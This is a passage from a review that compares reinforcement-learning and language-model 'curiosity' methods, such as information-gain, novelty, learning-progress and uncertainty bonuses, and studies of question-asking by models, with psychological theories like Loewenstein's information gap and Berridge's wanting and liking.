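Information gain is most closely linked to a theory of curiosity about answers. In the coin example, tails has a probability of a quarter and heads three-quarters, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.31 bits. This is the expected fall in entropy, which Golman and Loewenstein multiply by attention to get curiosity. But VIME measures uncertainty about the settings of the agent's whole model of the world. It has no equivalent of attention, which can keep a person thinking about one question while they ignore another that is just as uncertain.

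Surveys sometimes attribute psychological states to algorithms that don't model them. Wu sorts agents into those that avoid boredom and those that avoid both boredom and anxiety, and puts agents rewarded for learning progress or information gain in the second group. These agents get no reward for random noise, but only because they can't learn anything from it. Neither formula includes a penalty for high stimulation that would correspond to anxiety.

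Sun and colleagues build their framework on Berlyne's variables, Loewenstein's information gap and the inverted U. But the visit-count rewards they describe do not follow an inverted U, because they are always highest for states the agent has never seen. The framework also includes SMiRL, which rewards an agent for staying in states it already expects. This can teach a simulated walker to keep its balance, but it is close to the opposite of curiosity and has more in common with Freud's idea of keeping stimulation low.

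Patankar, Ouellet and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsically Motivated Graph Exploration Using Network Theories of Human Curiosity*, used a reward named after Loewenstein's theory to train agents to move through networks, such as web pages joined by links. They define a gap as a loop of links with an empty middle. For example, four pages linked in a ring form a gap, and a link across the ring would close it. At every step, the agent's reward is the number of gaps in the part of the network it has visited. The agent therefore gets more reward by opening gaps and leaving them open, whereas in Loewenstein's theory people want to close them.

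Patankar and colleagues chose this reward because an earlier study found that people browsing Wikipedia build networks with more and more gaps. That may describe browsing well, and adding their rewards to a standard method of ranking pages improved predictions of people's choices. But gaps can increase even if the reader wanted every answer, because each answer raises new questions.

### Knowing what one does not know

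Most intrinsic rewards leave out the central idea of Loewenstein's theory, that people are curious about things they know they don't know. Ady and colleagues object that such rewards are reactive, because the agent is rewarded for an observation only after making it, when it is no longer new. By contrast, someone reading a murder mystery who wonders who the murderer is wants a fact they have not yet seen.

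The objection needs qualifying, because a reinforcement-learning agent does look ahead. Its value estimates can lead it through several dull rooms to a place where surprises have been common. But it goes there because such places have been rewarding before, not to answer a particular question, and an unrelated surprise on the way would reward it just as well.

Ady and colleagues built a small agent to show what curiosity about a specific thing might look like. It moved around an 11-by-11 grid with a "bookshop" in the middle. Each time it entered the bookshop, the program induced curiosity by picking one of nine squares near the top as a target, which stood for the ending of a new book. The agent then followed a temporary set of values, V_c, that led straight to the target. It lost a point for every step, to imitate the discomfort of curiosity. When it reached the target, the curiosity ended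 and the temporary values went back to zero.

The agent also kept permanent values V, which it used when it was not curious. The program updated them with a changed form of the usual error:

δ = R + γV(next square) − [V(current square) + V_c(current square)]

V_c is negative while the agent is curious, so subtracting it raises δ. For example, if all permanent values and the task reward are zero and V_c is −5, then δ is +5. The agent changes its estimate by a hundredth of δ, so the square's value rises by 0.05. After 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the bookshop had the highest average value on the grid, because the agent had learned to return to the place that made it curious rather than to the old answers.

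This resembles someone who returns to a bookshop for another mystery instead of rereading the last one, and few theories of curiosity explain both the return and the lack of interest in rereading. But the agent's preference comes partly from the changed formula, which Ady and colleagues say they chose by intuition. They also gave the agent a perfect map and the location of the answer, and decided where its curiosity would start. The agent therefore never has to detect a gap in its own knowledge, which is the hardest part of the theory to program.

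### Wanting and liking in an agent

Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking seems to have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. An agent moves towards states with a high estimated value V, and receives the reward R when it gets there. V might correspond to wanting and R to liking, in which case the prediction error δ measures the difference between them. Marvin and Shohamy made a similar comparison when they subtracted people's curiosity about an answer from their satisfaction with it.

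The match breaks down as the agent learns, because V is an estimate of future reward that the agent corrects whenever it is wrong. Suppose an answer has an estimated value of 4 but always brings a reward of 2, and the agent closes half of the difference each time. The estimate falls to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and is soon almost exactly 2. Someone who craves a drug they no longer enjoy doesn't correct the craving in this way. V is more like reasoned desire, which depends on how good a person expects something to be. The error δ is a fair counterpart to disappointment, but not to a lasting difference between wanting and liking. R also isn't the same as pleasure, since the algorithm works whether or not the agent feels anything.

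Brains seem to make a similar comparison for information. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe neurons that respond to cues that regularly precede new pictures. These neurons are in the lateral habenula, a small region that sends signals to dopamine cells. Researchers have called their response an "information prediction error". It suggests that animals learn to anticipate information much as they learn to anticipate food, which they could do whether or not wanting and liking are separate.

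Some agents do keep two sets of values, but the sets are for two kinds of reward, not for wanting and liking. Burda and colleagues' agent estimates future game points and future intrinsic reward separately, then adds them. Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that people and animals probably have one system that seeks information and another that seeks rewards such as food, and combine the two only when they choose an action. They cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons signalled the size of a reward and the informativeness of a cue independently. Either system could still involve both wanting and liking.

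Ady and colleagues' agent is closer to Berridge's distinction, because it pursues a target that gives it no reward on arrival. In a thin sense, it wants the answer without liking it. But it is also escaping a penalty of one point per step, which makes it seem more like Litman's deprivation. Ady and colleagues report that the agent still behaved in a recognisably curious way without the penalty.

To imitate incentive salience, a designer could multiply the value of an answer by a factor that grows when the answer is available immediately, and use the result only to choose actions. The agent would still learn correctly how little reward a disappointing answer brings, but this would not reduce the factor. It could therefore keep giving up points to see the limit in the balloon game even after estimating that looking was not worth them.

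## Curiosity in language models

Large language models learn from text written by people, which is full of questions. A model may ask a question because it is imitating people, because someone told it to, or because training rewarded it for asking. The game-playing agents explored because their designers rewarded exploration, so the source of their behaviour was easier to identify.

Researchers use "curiosity" for three different things in language models. It can mean a bonus for uncertain or varied answers during training, a rule for choosing what to practise next, or asking questions in conversation.

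### Bonuses for uncertain answers

Many language models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. Models trained this way often settle early on one approach and stop trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, counter this with a bonus for solutions that the model itself considers improbable. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next word a probability. If the T words it chose had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the bonus is

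B = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

This is the average surprise per word. The total reward is

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

where r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that designers usually reduce during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, α and ω are both 1, and κ is 4, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.25.

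| | Every word had a 90% chance | Every word had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| **Wrong answer** | −0.89 | −0.75 |

The model is rewarded most for correct answers given with low confidence and penalized most for wrong answers given with high confidence. A limit prevents it from receiving a larger reward for a strange wrong answer than for a familiar correct one.

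Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on a model with four billion parameters. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 48.2% with ordinary training to 50.6% with the bonus. When they kept the weight of the bonus constant, the average stayed at 48.2%. The schedule that worked best was the one in which they used a strong bonus at first and then removed it.

The bonus also kept the model's confidence informative. By the end of ordinary training, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it stayed less confident when it was wrong. This matters for the information gap because a model cannot use its confidence to find gaps in its knowledge if it is equally confident about everything.

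Other bonuses reward variety more directly. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities. *ExTra* (2026) compares each solution with earlier ones and pays for the difference, but only if the answer is correct:

bonus = 1 − greatest similarity to an earlier solution

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several more, including a version of random network distillation.

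*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the prediction-error reward of Pathak's curiosity module. A second network learns to predict how the language model's internal activity will change with each word it writes. The reward bonus depends on the prediction error and applies only where the model chose a word other than its most probable one. The model keeps training on the problem it is trying to solve, such as packing circles into a square.

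Feng and colleagues compared this with the same training without the bonus. The largest gain was 18.3%, by the biggest of three models on a problem about matrices. The two smaller models gained 4.1% and 3.4%. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the results differed only in the fifth decimal place. Feng and colleagues averaged three runs for each figure but didn't report how much the runs varied, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

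### Uncertainty about words and about the world

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that bonuses like Dai and colleagues' depend on the model's own output rather than on how the world responds to it. Schmidhuber, who originated artificial curiosity, is a co-author. In their view, a curious agent predicts what its actions will do, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions that should improve them further, and keeps what it has learned. An agent that isn't given a subject must also choose what to investigate.

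The objection also applies to the internal predictions in *CURIO*. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their second network models the language model's representations rather than the outside problem, and that a large prediction error does not establish that an idea is new.

A word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to ignorance. For example, a model that splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" receives a bonus under Dai and colleagues' formula, although either word leads to the same answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a related result for simpler agents. In its example, an agent with a count-based bonus does best over 64 or more steps by watching a display of random labels, and never makes an inspection that would teach it something about the world.

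The objection is weaker in mathematics, where there is little outside world to explore and the model needs to find solutions it would not normally write. A bonus for improbable solutions can help it find them. The bonus is therefore useful for training, but it does not make the model want to answer a particular question.

### Choosing goals by predicted progress

Agents that choose what to practise come closer to a psychological theory. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applies the learning-progress hypothesis to a language model with goals stated in words. Earlier methods kept a separate record of progress for each goal, which works badly when the agent has tried few of its thousands of goals.

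Their agent learns to predict its own chance of success, C, at any goal g. It also keeps older versions of the predictor, so it can compare its present estimate with an earlier one:

progress(g) = |C now(g) − C earlier(g)|

Suppose the agent's estimated chance of growing a lion has risen from 10% to 40%, and its chance of picking up a chair from 95% to 97%. Progress is 0.30 for the lion and 0.02 for the chair, so the agent will choose the lion 15 times as often, apart from some random choices. Like Ten and colleagues' measure, the formula doesn't depend on the direction of change.

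The predictor is itself a language model and learns to treat similar goals alike. Success at growing a lion can therefore raise its estimate for growing a tiger, even if the agent has never tried to grow one. This also helps distinguish progress from luck, because each estimate draws on attempts at many related goals.

Gaven and colleagues tested the agent in a text game with 25,000 goals. Four-fifths of the goals were impossible, such as growing an animal in a scene with no water, and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. After 500,000 attempts, their method was the only one to reach 90% success in every category without experts grouping the goals beforehand. Choosing goals at random and keeping a separate record for each goal both fell short. An agent given the experts' groups learned faster.

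On goals outside its training set, the agent's predicted chance of success was off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 53 for the method with separate records. The agent's average error in predictions about carnivores was 30 points.

The agent decides what to do next using a representation of how well it can do a task, whereas Loewenstein's information gap concerns a missing piece of information. Someone who has stopped improving at chess may still badly want to know who won yesterday's match. The agent also did not have to think of its own goals, because the researchers supplied them.

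### Which questions count as curious?

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, studied the questions that language models ask people. They had GPT-5-mini sort the models' questions from four public collections of conversations. They counted questions as curious if they asked about missing knowledge, causes, alternatives, assumptions, other people's viewpoints or imagined changes. Questions that clarified a request, settled the format of an answer or merely kept the conversation going did not count. Human annotators agreed with 92% of GPT-5-mini's judgements about whether a question was curious.

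| Collection | Genuine questions | Curious questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| LMSYS | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| OASST1 (people playing the assistant) | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |

The paper gives a range of 17 to 28%, but the percentages in its table of counts are shares of all candidate questions, including lines of dialogue and quiz items that the models wrote for users. The shares above exclude those. People who played the assistant asked curious questions about as often as the models did, though the conversations differed in other ways. The conversations in the collections are mostly with older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

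Borah and colleagues then matched curious questions with other questions from similar conversations. In the three collections with real models, users' next messages were 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more likely to show curiosity after a curious question. However, in a separate analysis that followed users for five messages, with a different model as judge and a broader definition of curiosity, users showed less curiosity in the first three messages after a curious question. The effect on users is therefore uncertain, and users who were already interested may have prompted the curious questions.

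In an experiment, 50 people compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They usually preferred the direct answer, but more often said the curious question would make them want to explore the topic further.

The classification depends on what a question is about, not on what information the model lacks. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious, although a teacher might ask it only to make a student think. "What do you mean by that?" does not count, although the model may need the answer to continue. Leaving out such practical questions makes sense if curiosity is the desire for information for its own sake, but the remaining questions do not necessarily express that desire.

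### Questions from 18 countries

In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared questions written by language models with questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They told six models to imagine being from each country and to write questions on 16 topics. They then measured how ambiguous and open-ended the questions were, how well their ideas connected, and how often they used rhetorical devices.

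The models' questions were more open-ended, less ambiguous and less closely connected than people's. People's questions varied more between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.079 compared with 0.029 for the models. The models' style was closest to that of people in Western countries. Llama 3 8B was the closest to people overall, with an average distance of 0.25, and GPT-5 was the furthest, at 0.42.

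The models were poor at predicting which topics interested people. The correlation between their rankings and the number of questions people posted was 0.17 for Llama 3 8B and negative for the other five. With only 16 topics, a correlation of 0.17 could easily be due to chance.

Further training on people's questions brought Llama's style closer to theirs and changed how often it asked questions. The researchers gave each version 70 open-ended statements, such as a remark about a guest walking straight into someone's kitchen, and told it to be curious. One trained version responded with a question 75% of the time, another 20% of the time, and the version without this training never did.

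The researchers also had models write extra questions before solving problems about cultural customs. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 56.2% on one test, with smaller gains on two others. But a model also answered these questions, so the process added no new information. The gain shows that dividing a problem into smaller questions can help, but doing so need not involve curiosity.

A person who posts a question online usually wants a reply. The models wrote questions because the researchers prompted them to, and received no answers to most of those questions. The comparison therefore measures how well models imitate the questions of curious people.

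### Groups of models

In *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) put several copies of a model in a group and told all, one or none of them to be curious. The curious copies asked the others questions before the group gave its answer. The experiments covered six models and eight tasks, including writing stories, answering common-sense questions and assigning jobs to people without following gender stereotypes.

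Groups with curious members did better on seven of the eight tasks. The variety of ideas in their stories rose by up to 20.6%, and the rate of stereotyped answers fell by 14.9 percentage points. These groups did worse on a test that required several steps of factual reasoning. Some of the gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Telling models to be curious may also make them more careful, so the researchers ran a control in which both groups received the same advice about fairness and revising their answers, but only one group had to ask about a missing fact or an overlooked assumption. With the two models they tested, that group still gave fewer stereotyped answers, but the results for reasoning were mixed. On the two question-answering tests, a model working alone also achieved more for the amount of text it processed.

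Groups with one curious member sometimes did better than groups with several. The researchers suggest that when every copy asks questions, the questions overlap and distract the group. This finding is about how to organise a discussion. The copies asked questions because of their instructions, and the experiment didn't measure whether a copy was uncertain before it asked one.

### Does uncertainty cause the question?

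Loewenstein's idea would apply to a model only if the model represented what it does not know and that uncertainty caused it to look for the answer. Dai and colleagues' bonus measures uncertainty but does not lead to a question, while the studies of conversations and groups look at questions without measuring uncertainty.

*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that searches for outside information when it is uncertain how to use an unfamiliar phone app, then writes a summary for later use. As in the information-gap theory, uncertainty triggers the search, but the agent seeks the information because it needs it for a task, not out of curiosity for its own sake.

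WorldLLM is a better candidate, and Amayuelas and colleagues give it as an example of a curious system. It keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and revises them after each result. It favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict poorly, and receives no reward for any other task. It therefore has both a representation of what it does not understand and an incentive to investigate it. However, it has no equivalent of attention, and people specified the kinds of hypothesis it could consider.

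Amayuelas and colleagues' definition is stricter than Loewenstein's theory in that it requires an agent to keep what it learns after the text of the conversation is gone. A person with severe amnesia can be curious about a visitor's name and forget it a minute later, so a passing episode of curiosity does not require lasting memory.

Researchers could test whether uncertainty causes an ordinary chatbot's questions by measuring how uncertain it is about several facts, then telling it one of them at random. If so, it should stop asking about that fact and continue asking about the others. But a model that only imitates people might do the same, since people seldom ask about something they have just read. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the internal activity that represents the uncertainty and change it while keeping the conversation the same. If the questions then changed,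 imitation of the surrounding text alone could not explain them.

### Wanting and liking in a language model

Behaviour can show that information acts as a reward for a model, for example if the model gives up points to see answers that could not improve its score, and gives up more for some answers than for others. None of these studies offered models such a choice. Even a model that gave up points might be acting on an estimate of the answer's value, which is closer to reasoned desire than to Berridge's wanting.

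The balloon game could help separate the two. Researchers would ask a model how many points seeing the balloon's limit was worth, then let it spend points to look. A model that kept spending more than its own estimate would resemble a person who gives in to temptation. But the mismatch could also arise simply because the model learned its estimates from text about sensible decisions and its choices from stories about people who cannot resist looking.

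Liking is harder to detect. Berridge could use rats' lip-licking as a sign of liking because drugs changed it separately from the pursuit of food. A language model can write that an answer is fascinating, but it learned such sentences from people, and further training can make it write them more or less often, so they are poor evidence of enjoyment. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues use "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and make no claim about an inner state.

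Researchers could look inside a model for a signal that appears when the model gets an answer, is separate from whatever made it seek that answer, and makes it more likely to seek similar answers later. Such a signal would serve some of the functions that liking serves in people, but it would not show that the model feels pleasure.
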